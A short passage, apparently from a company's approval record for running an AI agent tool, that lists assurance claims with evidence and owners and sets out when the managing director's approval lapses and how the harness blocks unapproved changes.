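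| Somebody sees the tool's errors | A deliberate failure at 2 a.m. reached the on-call phone within four minutes | The harness sends a test alert every Monday | Carl, support | 4 January 2027 |
| The hosting company keeps its other customers out of this machine | The company's contract and latest audit. Ann can't test this herself | None. Eve accepts the risk | Eve, managing director | 1 June 2027 |

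Eve's approval lapses before the next review date if anyone installs a new version of the tool, connects another source of documents, or lets the agent send messages without approval. The harness can detect the first two changes by comparing the tool's version and list of sources with the record, and it does not start the tool if either differs. The authorizer controls outgoing mail, so only Eve can change its approval rule.
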